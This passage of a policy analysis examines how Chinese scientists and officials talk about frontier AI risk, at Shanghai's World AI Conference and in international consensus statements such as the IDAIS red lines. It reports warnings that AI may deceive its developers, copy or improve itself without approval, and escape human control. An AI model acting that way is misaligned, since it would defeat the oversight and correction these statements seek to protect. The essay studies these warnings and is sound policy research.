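| Side forums | Specialists, companies and officials | Experts whom the host chooses, often in more detail |
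| Closed meetings | Participants only | Officials and experts, more candidly, with little or no public record |
| Trade exhibition | The public and business customers | Company staff promoting products |

At the 2026 conference, officials and academics gave the leadership speeches in a building across the street from the exhibition crowds. Sacks, one of five analysts who commented in DigiChina's *Forum*, noticed the speeches' careful language, which companies study for hints about policy. Participants in the smaller forums she attended discussed in more detail how to govern AI agents. They asked, for example, whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers for life.

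People can speak more frankly in closed meetings. In 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several university institutes held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Americans have used the conference similarly. Before the 2026 event, Kelly and Beall wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that it would be their next opportunity to continue the talks on loss of control they had begun in Shanghai and Beijing.

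Alvin Wang Graylin attended the conference in 2026. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he writes that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. Several contacts told him that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. A laboratory head would be unlikely to say this at the opening ceremony. But Graylin doesn't name his contacts, and they had a reason to stress the point because they were arguing against American restrictions on chips.

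### From Jack Ma to the premier

At the opening of the first conference on 17 September 2018, Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Party secretary and now China's premier, read out a letter from Xi. Xi called AI a development opportunity that would bring "new issues" (新课题) in law, security, employment, ethics and governance.

Jack Ma (马云), then chairman of the e-commerce company Alibaba, told the same audience that machines have intelligence, animals have instinct and people have wisdom (机器有智能，动物有本能，人类有智慧). A transcript appears in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a compilation of the speeches. Ma said that machines could become cleverer, faster and stronger than people but would never have values, dreams or love. He made the point with a pun on the Chinese words for "chip" (芯) and "heart" (心), which are both pronounced *xin*. He said people's real worry should be that their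 own wisdom might stop growing.

Ma's speech was mostly reassurance. He expected machines to become cleverer than people, as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi do, but he thought that their lack of values would keep people ahead. That doesn't follow, because in Zeng's example of a badly written order, the machine kills people without having any values.

Ma also made the comparison with aviation that Gong Ke would use in 2026. Early aeroplanes often crashed, he said, but nobody abolished the industry or regulated it as if planes were trains. He thought governments should make sure self-driving cars are safe and let the market determine whether taxi drivers keep their jobs.

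Two other company founders came closer to a warning. Pony Ma (马化腾) of Tencent said that criminals were already using AI to hide computer viruses and to target fraud more precisely. He asked whether future AI could be "knowable, controllable, usable and reliable" (可知、可控、可用、可靠), and how to prevent it from harming individuals or humanity as a whole. Robin Li (李彦宏) of Baidu called safety and controllability the highest principle of AI ethics. Neither suggested slowing down, and Li told companies that they would disappear if they failed to adopt AI.

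In August 2019 Jack Ma debated Elon Musk at the conference. Musk had warned for years that AI could endanger humanity, while Ma remained confident that people would stay ahead of machines. Thome notes that they agreed on some topics, such as population. The organisers thus gave a famous pessimist a prominent place, though they paired him with China's best-known optimist.

In 2024, Premier Li Qiang became the first official of his rank to attend the conference. It issued a Shanghai Declaration that put promoting AI development first and maintaining AI safety second. The discussion was more specific at a side forum on 5 July, where Concordia AI brought together Zhang Yaqin, Gao Wen, Zhou Bowen, Zeng Yi and Yoshua Bengio to discuss topics including the limits of existing safety methods.

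### Hinton, Zheng and the Shanghai Consensus in 2025

Li Qiang opened the next conference on 26 July 2025. He acknowledged that AI's risks were "drawing widespread attention", called for a global consensus on how to balance development and safety, and said people should always control AI. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) points out that Donald Trump had announced a plan to cut AI regulation days earlier, so Li's caution also contrasted with Washington's approach.

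Judging by the official summary, Li's message was much the same as in 2024. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, citing staff who were in the hall, reports that he discussed some of these subjects in more depth, but the government never published his full remarks.

The conference also released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It called for safety tests that different countries would recognise, information sharing about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. But the plan appeared in the conference's name, not the central government's, and didn't identify a ministry to carry it out.

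Geoffrey Hinton warned about the danger of an AI takeover in a keynote at the main forum, on what seems to have been his first visit to China. He compared humanity to someone with a tiger cub as a pet, who must either get rid of it or make sure it never wants to kill its owner. He argued that people won't get rid of AI because it is too useful, so they need to learn how to train it to be benevolent. He thought that rival governments could cooperate on this because none of them wants AI to take over.

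The comparison makes the danger easy to grasp, but a tiger gets its instincts from evolution, whereas developers strongly influence what an AI system learns. That should make Hinton's remedy easier, if someone can tell whether the training has worked.

Hinton also spoke to officials in private. Before the conference, he, Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft met Chen Jining (陈吉宁), Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng (龙腾), a vice minister of science and technology. According to the official account of the second meeting, Hinton said that AI "must remain under human control" and that it was a promising area for cooperation. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised the risk of losing control of AI, as he did in public, but no specific risk appears in either official account.

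Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a more surprising warning. He had lectured the Politburo on AI that April and hadn't previously spoken in public about the dangers of frontier AI. Most of his main-forum speech was about systems that understand goals and make their own plans, but he devoted one slide to safety and governance. He said that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

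Zheng also warned that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight. If AI improves faster, people have less time to examine each version, and competition gives them a reason to skip the examination. His slide on recursive self-improvement shows that a scientist whom the leadership had recently consulted was willing to raise the subject on an official stage, though it doesn't show that he told the Politburo the same thing.

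That year, CnAISDA organised WAIC's first plenary session devoted explicitly to safety. A few weeks earlier, the Carnegie Endowment study by Singer and colleagues had called the conference an early test of how seriously top leaders would engage. The association got three hours on the first day, but the officials who spoke were a deputy mayor of Shanghai and Huo Fupeng of the state planning agency, not national leaders. Huo did confirm that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had said publicly before.

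At the same session, CAICT's Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CnAISDA also released new voluntary safety commitments for companies, and the number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. The revised text committed signatories to preventing risks in "frontier fields" without defining the term, and dropped the earlier references to agents and robots.

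The bluntest statement of the week came from outside the official programme. Scientists at that month's IDAIS meeting in Shanghai signed the Shanghai Consensus, which warned that advanced AI may deceive people and "escape our control". They made three demands:

- Developers of frontier AI should give assurances that their systems are safe.
- The world should agree on red lines for AI behaviour, and people should be able to verify that nobody crosses them.
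- Governments and others should invest in research on AI that is safe by design.

The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, as well as Zhu Yibo (朱亦博), a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun, which would itself have to meet the first demand. The second demand is the hardest. A rule that no AI may copy itself without permission is easy to write, but inspectors could check it only with access to data centres that companies and governments prefer to keep closed.

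Some of the same concerns came up in the official programme. In the same week as his interview with Yicai, Yao joined Stuart Russell and Zhou Bowen on a main-forum panel where safety was a prominent topic.

### Xi's keynote and the phrase "loss of control"

On 17 July 2026, Xi spoke at WAIC in person for the first time. Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) makes four proposals to other countries: be open and innovate, take risks seriously, respect different civilisations, and improve global governance.

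In his second proposal, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always remain under human control. In the same paragraph, he opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI, a complaint China often makes about American restrictions.

Near the end of the speech, the speaker said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The official English translation is "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". "Constantly" suggests routine maintenance, while the Chinese word, 及时, implies that the measures have to be ready in time.

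Another passage changes more noticeably in translation. The Chinese text uses the usual formula about development and security, whereas in the English version China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". A foreign reader could easily miss that Xi gave development the same weight.

Analysts interpret the reference to loss of control differently. MIRI presents it as a warning that AI could escape human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, also thinks it probably refers to systems that misbehave, but doubts that the leadership is worried about misalignment as Western researchers understand it. She points to an essay that the Party's main theoretical journal had published the day before. The essay seemed to define human control more broadly, as people keeping their judgement, independence and power. By that definition,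 people could lose control if they stopped thinking for themselves, even if every machine worked as instructed.

Arcesati sees one hint of concern about the systems themselves in Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), but the hint is weak because TC260 uses the word "inherent" so broadly.

The words *fangfan shikong* (防范失控) are better evidence. Xi used the same four characters as TC260's principle, and his speechwriters presumably knew their official use. MIRI's reading is therefore plausible, but Xi didn't say how likely a loss of control was or mention extinction.

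Two people who attended the conference disagree about how much the phrase matters. Paul Triolo calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking" and quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that the comments "could have been written by me". Graylin found that regulators still cared mainly about politically sensitive content, and that laboratories gave little priority to loss of control. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thinks cooperation against criminals who misuse AI is more realistic.

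Triolo and Graylin were partly describing different groups. Triolo's evidence comes largely from safety institutes and the people who test models, while Graylin's comes from companies and contacts close to the regulators. Graylin himself notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions. Xi's speech could give those institutions more standing long before it changes what companies test.

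Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the timing reflects China's technical progress. Officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, but they are now close to the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the change to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish.

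### Bengio, the safety forum and Fudan's report

Hinton and Schmidt did not attend in 2026. Bengio addressed the conference remotely and proposed three principles: compulsory safety verification, standard methods of risk management, and a fair distribution of AI's gains. Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* mentions the principles in a single sentence. Fair distribution fitted Xi's speech well, but compulsory verification would be a much bigger change for Chinese companies, most of whose safety commitments are voluntary.

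Bengio also spoke at Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, with Zhou Bowen, Xue Lan, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill. They discussed open models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, which had taken up part of one slide in Zheng's speech a year earlier.

On 19 July Concordia AI launched the second version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In May it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". These findings, from an organisation that runs its own forum and tests, are more troubling than anything in the official speeches.

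A report on superintelligence appeared on the day Xi spoke. Its publishers were Fudan University's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future and the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which WAIC itself had launched at its 2025 opening ceremony. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) led the 12 authors. They want people to stop thinking of superintelligence as a stronger version of today's AI. In the Chinese text, Yang and colleagues reject three common assumptions:

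1. AI develops continuously from narrow systems to general and then superintelligent ones.
2. People can sort AI systems and their risks neatly into levels.
3. AI is a tool.

They think the third assumption makes it easy to overlook the dangers of very powerful AI. Xi had said the same day that AI should be humanity's "trusted tool" (可信工具). Yang's team was not replying to him, since they must have finished the report before he spoke, and he was describing what AI ought to be. But the timing shows that scholars at a forum of the president's own conference could question a basic idea in his speech, at least in philosophical language.

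Their main concept is "spherical risk" (球状风险), which they base on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that people become who they are inside shared spaces, such as a family or a nation. They argue that AI creates new spaces like these, and that the danger grows inside the relationship between a person and the AI. Their example is a 36-year-old American who died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini. His father has sued Google. They argue that the man's exchanges with the chatbot gradually changed how he thought and felt, so neither a technical fault nor his psychology fully explains his death.

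The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026), an English summary, calls these "existential spherical risks", which a reader could take to mean human extinction. The Chinese report's main term is 存在论风险 (*cunzailun fengxian*), a risk to the way people exist, not *shengcun fengxian*, the usual term for existential risk. A society where everyone is safe but nobody can live without a chatbot would be a disaster in the first sense but not clearly in the second.

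The paper also argues that the usual method of identifying a risk, measuring it and setting a threshold will fail for superintelligence, because nobody can estimate the probabilities. Its example is the risk management framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released at WAIC in 2025, which sets warning thresholds and red lines for dangers such as self-replication and deception. The criticism is only partly convincing. Testers don't need to know the probability of disaster to find out whether a model can copy itself, though they may well miss abilities that nobody thought to test.

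The proposed remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. Software would monitor friction between them, suspend any conflict, and pass the decision to a human committee. But a contract needs someone to enforce it. Thomas Hobbes, whose theory the paper discusses, gave that job to an all-powerful sovereign. A superintelligence that people can't control could refuse to suspend its actions, so the plan assumes the control that people might lose. It looks more useful for chatbots that foster dependence, because a company can still change them or switch them off.

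### How much of the conference is about safety

Concordia AI counted 15 forums on safety and governance at the conference in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The 2025 conference had more than 100 forums, so these made up at most about one in six, and the count includes governance forums that may have had little to do with loss of control.

In 2026 the conference had more than 150 forums, over 1,100 exhibitors and more than 100,000 square metres of exhibition space, according to Foreign Ministry figures reported by Zhitongcaijing. If safety and governance again had 16 forums, their share fell to about a tenth, though the actual number of forums may have been higher. Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* found both subjects prominent throughout, though applications and computing power had the most forums.

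At the exhibition, by contrast, robots filled an entire floor, and one took six minutes to make a cup of tea. In-person visits passed 400,000, and tickets reportedly resold for more than 1,000 yuan. At evening gatherings, Sixth Tone's reporter met founders who had spent years of savings and were afraid of moving too slowly.

National coverage also favoured the leaders and the products. The next day, the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) printed Xi's speech on its second page, and CCTV broadcast its *Topics in Focus* episode about it. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reported on the main forum the same day. A Xinhua feature (2026) opened with Xi's sentence about leading AI with human wisdom and international consensus. The opening left out the sentence immediately before it in the speech, the one about loss of control.

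Coverage of foreign guests could be selective too. At the 2025 conference, Schmidt proposed red lines for AI and called for China and the United States to keep it under human control. A Xinhua article that Thome cites quoted him on the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models. Xinhua may have reported his proposals elsewhere, but a foreigner's praise suits a story about national success better than his advice on red lines does.

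### A platform for warnings or for diplomacy

Thome sees WAIC mainly as a way to spread China's vision of AI, first at home and increasingly abroad. The strongest evidence for this is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 conference. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke. Its reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy.

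At the conference, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He announced nothing comparable for safety research or model testing.

WAICO may compete with the United Nations or complement it. Graylin thinks that China wants to compete, but that WAICO's agenda of training and access to computing power largely matches what the UN has proposed for developing countries. Many governments want this kind of help. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva that month, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their own capacity first.

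The case for WAIC as a platform for warnings rests on what people have been able to say there without having to present the danger as a purely American problem. Zheng raised recursive self-improvement in the main forum, Yu warned about weapons of mass destruction at a plenary session, and Hinton's visit gave him access to a member of the Politburo.

These two uses of the conference support each other. A government that wants to lead the global discussion of AI has to show that it takes the dangers seriously, so it needs credible people to describe them. But the same aim favours warnings about risks to humanity in general, which end in a call for cooperation, over warnings about a particular Chinese company's latest release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day before the 2026 conference opened, and the launch became one of the week's biggest stories. Britain's testers did not report problems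 with the model until the following month.

Diplomacy alone doesn't explain Xi's sentence about loss of control. The Foreign Ministry's English account of the ceremony, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits that sentence but keeps the phrase "under human control". If the government had included the warning mainly to impress foreigners, the ministry would have had good reason to repeat it. CCTV repeated it in Chinese to a domestic audience. This is modest evidence, since foreigners could read the full speech in English the same day. Xi may also have had the coming talks with Washington in mind. But developing countries were asking mainly for training and technology, so he didn't need to mention loss of control to win their support.

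## What the same scientists sign and say abroad

Several of the scientists who speak at WAIC have endorsed stronger language before international audiences. Much of that record consists of group statements, which are weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than a speech or an interview. Signers accept the whole text, often after others have drafted and negotiated it, and outsiders can't tell which sentences they care about.

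### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is the shortest and best known of these texts. In its single sentence, the signatories ask the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

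TechNode reported that more than 370 people had signed the Center for AI Safety's AI extinction statement, including three Chinese experts: Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The list also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Alvin Wang Graylin, who was then China president of the electronics company HTC and later reported from WAIC. The signatures are presumably genuine, since the centre confirmed each one by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

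The centre kept the statement short so that people who found it hard to voice such concerns could sign, so signing it commits a person to very little. It includes no probability, date or cause, and no specific action for companies or governments to take. For example, Zhang could have signed because he thought extinction very unlikely but worth preventing, and Zeng because he thought it a serious danger within his lifetime.

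### Zeng at the Security Council

Seven weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Zeng gave his own views in a briefing to the UN Security Council. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), this was the council's first formal meeting on AI. Britain held the presidency that month, and the other scheduled briefers were the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

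Zeng's full text appears in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). He told the Council that AI might replace people and drive them to extinction, a danger he saw in both the near and the distant future. He said the risk exists in the short term because people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and the AI doesn't understand life or death. In the long term, a superintelligence would have no practical reason to protect people, and he thought it might take decades to give it one.

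The short-term reason is weaker. A system that exploits human weaknesses could ruin many people, but Zeng didn't explain how it would kill everyone. His remarks on weapons suggest one possible way, which is that commanders rely on a machine that doesn't understand death. He said that AI should never directly decide to kill people and that humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. He also warned against overloading the people who supervise AI weapons, because human control has to be "sufficient, effective and responsible". He didn't want AI to automate diplomacy either, especially negotiations between countries.

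His main request was that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, since experts might find it easier than governments to reach a consensus. He didn't call for a pause, although he had signed the pause letter four months earlier.

According to MIRI, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that the technology must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng's call for human control was therefore close to the official position. His extinction warning went further than anything MIRI quotes from Zhang, so it is better evidence of Zeng's own view. The United Nations summary of the meeting includes the warning, so Zeng did deliver it in the chamber.

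### The statement before Bletchley

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the resulting statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI summit opened at Bletchley Park. The 19 signatories included Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

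They wrote that "we believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is stronger, because it has 将 ("will") where the English has "may". In the Chinese version, developers must also get regulators' approval (以获得监管机构的批准) by proving that their systems will not cross red lines, whereas in the English they need only show this "to regulators' satisfaction".

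The signatories made several demands of governments and developers:

- Governments should require registration of models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies, monitor large data centres and track incidents.
- Independent auditors should examine frontier developers' models and information security.
- Operators should immediately shut down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies.
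- Leading developers should spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund outside safety research in at least the same proportion.

Press coverage of the Bletchley summit seems to describe the Ditchley statement. *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a news report that several Chinese academics attending the summit had signed a warning that AI "will" pose an existential risk. The report said they wanted an international regulatory body and 30 per cent of research budgets for safety. The Ditchley text calls only for an international "coordination process" and asks for a third of research budgets. The other details match so closely that the reporter probably simplified the Ditchley text rather than describing a second statement.

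### Red lines in Beijing and safety cases in Venice

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, took place in Beijing, and Huang Tiejun's academy, BAAI, was the Chinese partner. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants wrote that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed five red lines:

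1. Unless people explicitly approve and help, an AI system should be unable to copy or improve itself.
2. No system should act to increase its own power unduly.
3. No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four.

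Enforcing the other lines depends on the fifth, because regulators can't enforce a limit on a model that reliably hides what it can do. Most of the lines forbid an ability, so a developer could cross one before its model had harmed anyone. Testers would therefore have to find dangerous abilities before models used them, which is harder than investigating an attack.

The signatories repeated the demand for a third of research budgets. They also wanted countries to register large training runs. A country's access to world markets would depend on its rules passing an international audit, and developers would have to show that their systems were safe, for instance through "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". That phrase fits Yao's complaint that large models lack theoretical guarantees.

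*AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, including Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng, Huang, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. The list that IDAIS published also includes Zhang Peng (张鹏), the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang (李航), the head of research at ByteDance. Those two names are the most surprising because the spending demand, though not binding, applied to developers like their companies.

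On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' account, and officials may express enthusiasm out of politeness for a proposal they don't intend to adopt.

The meeting in Venice that September dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for agreements on emergency preparedness, a system of safety assurance, and research into ways for states to check each other's claims. Under the assurance system, a model that passed an "early-warning threshold" would need a "high-confidence safety case" before deployment, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists that the design was safe. Testing alone would not be enough, because it gives only a rough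 picture of a model.

That is a very demanding standard, and the signatories admitted that people had "not yet developed the necessary science" to control such systems. Until that science existed, a regulator who enforced the rule strictly would have to keep the most capable models off the market. Although the Venice statement never uses the word "pause", it therefore amounts to a conditional ban on deploying them.

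Yao, Zeng, Xue and Fu signed in Venice, along with Tang Jie (唐杰), Zhipu's chief scientist. Zhang Yaqin helped convene the meeting, and the organisers' IDAIS page lists him as a signatory, though another copy of the list omits him.

### London and the turn towards attacks

The Shanghai Consensus of July 2025 was mostly about deception. The fifth IDAIS meeting followed at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed its statement, according to the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences' *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

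The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in Chinese and English, is about people who use AI to attack others. The signatories predicted that individuals and groups "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure and to agree with developers on thresholds that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They wanted these rules in a legal compact because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. They also said developers of the most dangerous hacking models should check users' identities and give trusted defenders early access.

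On biology, the signatories wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. Their evidence about beginners was more limited. By mid-2025, they wrote, AI could help non-experts with only "some steps" of laboratory work. They recommended compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and wanted developers of open models to research ways to remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data.

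| | Near Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest danger named | Existential risk | Existential risk | Catastrophe for all of humanity | Mass casualties from attacks |
| Registration of powerful models | Yes | Yes, and of training runs | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Stopping a dangerous system | Immediate shutdown of all copies | State powers to limit its spread and use | Tripwires and automatic shutdown | Delayed release and restricted access |
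| Research money for safety | One third | One third | A "significant fraction" | No figure |

The London text doesn't mention red lines either. But its signatories describe frontier systems that can carry out offensive operations, which comes close to saying that AI has crossed the fourth Beijing line. Loss of control appears only in the last paragraph, as one of the future dangers for which hacking should serve as a warning.

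The signatories may have turned to misuse because it had become more immediate. Governments can also agree more easily about terrorists than about hypothetical machines, and the statement gives the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. But the Ditchley statement had already warned that AI might soon help terrorists. Each meeting has its own theme, so the sixth could well return to loss of control.

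The prediction about hacking runs until April 2027. In October, CrowdStrike reported attacks that used DeepSeek's model. These attacks fit the general direction of the prediction, but they don't show that small groups have state-level abilities.

The two versions also give different figures for what is at stake. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at risk, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives (数千亿美元、数千万条生命). At least one version must contain a mistake, and whoever checked the translation evidently didn't treat the numbers as careful estimates.

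### How much a signature shows

Yao has signed all five IDAIS statements and started the meetings with Zhang Yaqin, Bengio and Russell. This is much better evidence of concern than a single signature, because someone who only wanted to be polite to foreign colleagues wouldn't need to help organise five meetings in three years. But it doesn't show that Yao agrees with every demand in the statements.

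The signatories' remarks can be milder than the texts they sign. The Ditchley press release quotes Yao as saying that people should "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI", and Zhang as wanting governments and companies to "invest heavily" in safety research. Neither mentions existential risk or a third of the budget. Russell was much harsher, saying that developers who can't show that their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The organisers presumably wanted striking quotations, so Yao and Zhang may not have given them anything stronger.

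After Venice, Zhang claimed in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference for policy. He gives no example, and as a founder of the meetings he has an interest in saying so. The phrase "early warning thresholds" reappeared five months after Venice in the English version of the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris. Xue signed in Venice and later presented CnAISDA, so he or a colleague may have carried the phrase over. That wouldn't show that the Chinese government used the statements, because CnAISDA isn't the government.

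It is easier to tell that Zeng has thought about what the group's statement says, because he has used its ideas in his own work. In slides for a talk in Japan, he cites the IDAIS red lines and adds red lines for people, such as never giving up meaningful human control.

### The Capitol Hill panel

Ten days after the London meeting, Xue and Zeng joined a public discussion organised by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua dates it to 30 April 2026, when it was still the evening of 29 April in Washington. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), the two men took part online, and the other speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. The event lasted about 75 minutes.

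It drew criticism before it began. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* called Xue and Zeng officials linked to China's science ministry, because Xue chairs the national committee on AI governance. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute respected Sanders's concerns but objected to discussing them with "foreign adversaries". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen also criticised the invitation. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could talk too.

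Sanders announced the event as *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation* and wrote that the danger was "not science fiction". Xue's institute, the Institute for AI International Governance, used similar terms in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). It reported a "joint warning" and said that the four speakers had "converged" on several points, including that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome.

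A week later Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance published a transcript of three answers Xue gave Sanders. He didn't mention extinction, existential risk or loss of control in any of them. He began by calling AI a transformative change that people must "learn how to embrace".

Sanders first asked whether the world had come together to address the threat from AI. Xue said the world's efforts were "not enough and not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, governance that moves more slowly than the technology, and rivalry that keeps the leading countries from working together.

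His second answer, about Chinese regulation, was mostly his usual case for agile governance. He described how China had started with principles, then passed laws on data and cybersecurity, and later added rules for particular technologies such as generative AI. He said regulators should prefer a nudge to heavy punishment, except where there is a clear danger to the public interest. He conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems" but didn't name any.

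Sanders then asked how the United States and China could work together. Xue rejected the "inaccurate narrative" that they are in an AI race, arguing that a disruptive innovation could put companies from other countries in the lead. He proposed joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones get access to AI. The only prospect he called "frightening" was a world in which a few countries and companies held the most powerful tools and everyone else had nothing.

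Sanders had asked about institutions, so these answers don't show that Xue doubts the larger danger. Three months later, Xue told *People's Daily* that loss of control was the most concerning risk. But someone who read only the transcript would see a policy scholar worried about weak cooperation and unequal access.

Zeng spoke more directly about catastrophe. MIRI quotes him as saying that people lack "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk to humans. According to Broadband Breakfast, he also said that current systems pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the technology understands. He traced all 94 classes of safety threats in his institute's benchmark to human behaviour in the training data, saying "AI is a mirror." This explanation is too sweeping, since a badly written order can also make a system dangerous, as in his own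 example of the AI that kills people to get computing power.

The two scientists based in North America made the most alarming statements. Tegmark said the risk of civilisational collapse was probably "a lot higher than 20%" if AI remained unregulated, and Krueger called the situation an "acute crisis".

Broadband Breakfast reports that all four agreed that warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's, which put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, were not overstated. This would be a much stronger statement from Xue than anything in the transcript, but neither source quotes his words. He may only have agreed briefly when the whole panel was asked, which is closer to signing a group statement than to giving his own warning.

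## How their messages at home and abroad compare

Xue Lan described AI's dangers more mildly to an American senator in April 2026 than to *People's Daily* three months later. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese scientists frightened foreigners and reassured their own public. Zeng Yi's 2023 statements fit that pattern better, since he spoke of extinction at the United Nations but not in a Shanghai newspaper. Anyone free to pick quotations can find a gap in either direction, so a fair test needs rules for choosing them.

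### Rules for a fair comparison

A comparison of statements made in China and abroad should use the same speaker, because Zeng and Gao Wen would disagree wherever they spoke. The two statements should be close together in time, since both the technology and the official language can change within months. They should also be about the same risk, since a professor who discusses deepfakes in Beijing and extinction in London may not have changed his mind about either.

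The next step is to note five things about each statement: how severe a harm the speaker describes, how likely they think it is, what they want done, whether they mention rivalry between countries, and whether they mention the benefits of AI. The last two matter because a speaker can repeat the same warning but soften it by praising the technology at length or blaming another country for the danger.

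The table does this for four pairs. A dash means that there is no firm basis for a code.

| Statement | Severity | Likelihood | Remedy | Rivalry | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, *Wenhui Bao*, May 2023 | Lost trust; as important as climate change | Actual risks within weeks | Six-month pause, laws, technical safeguards | No | Yes, but limited |
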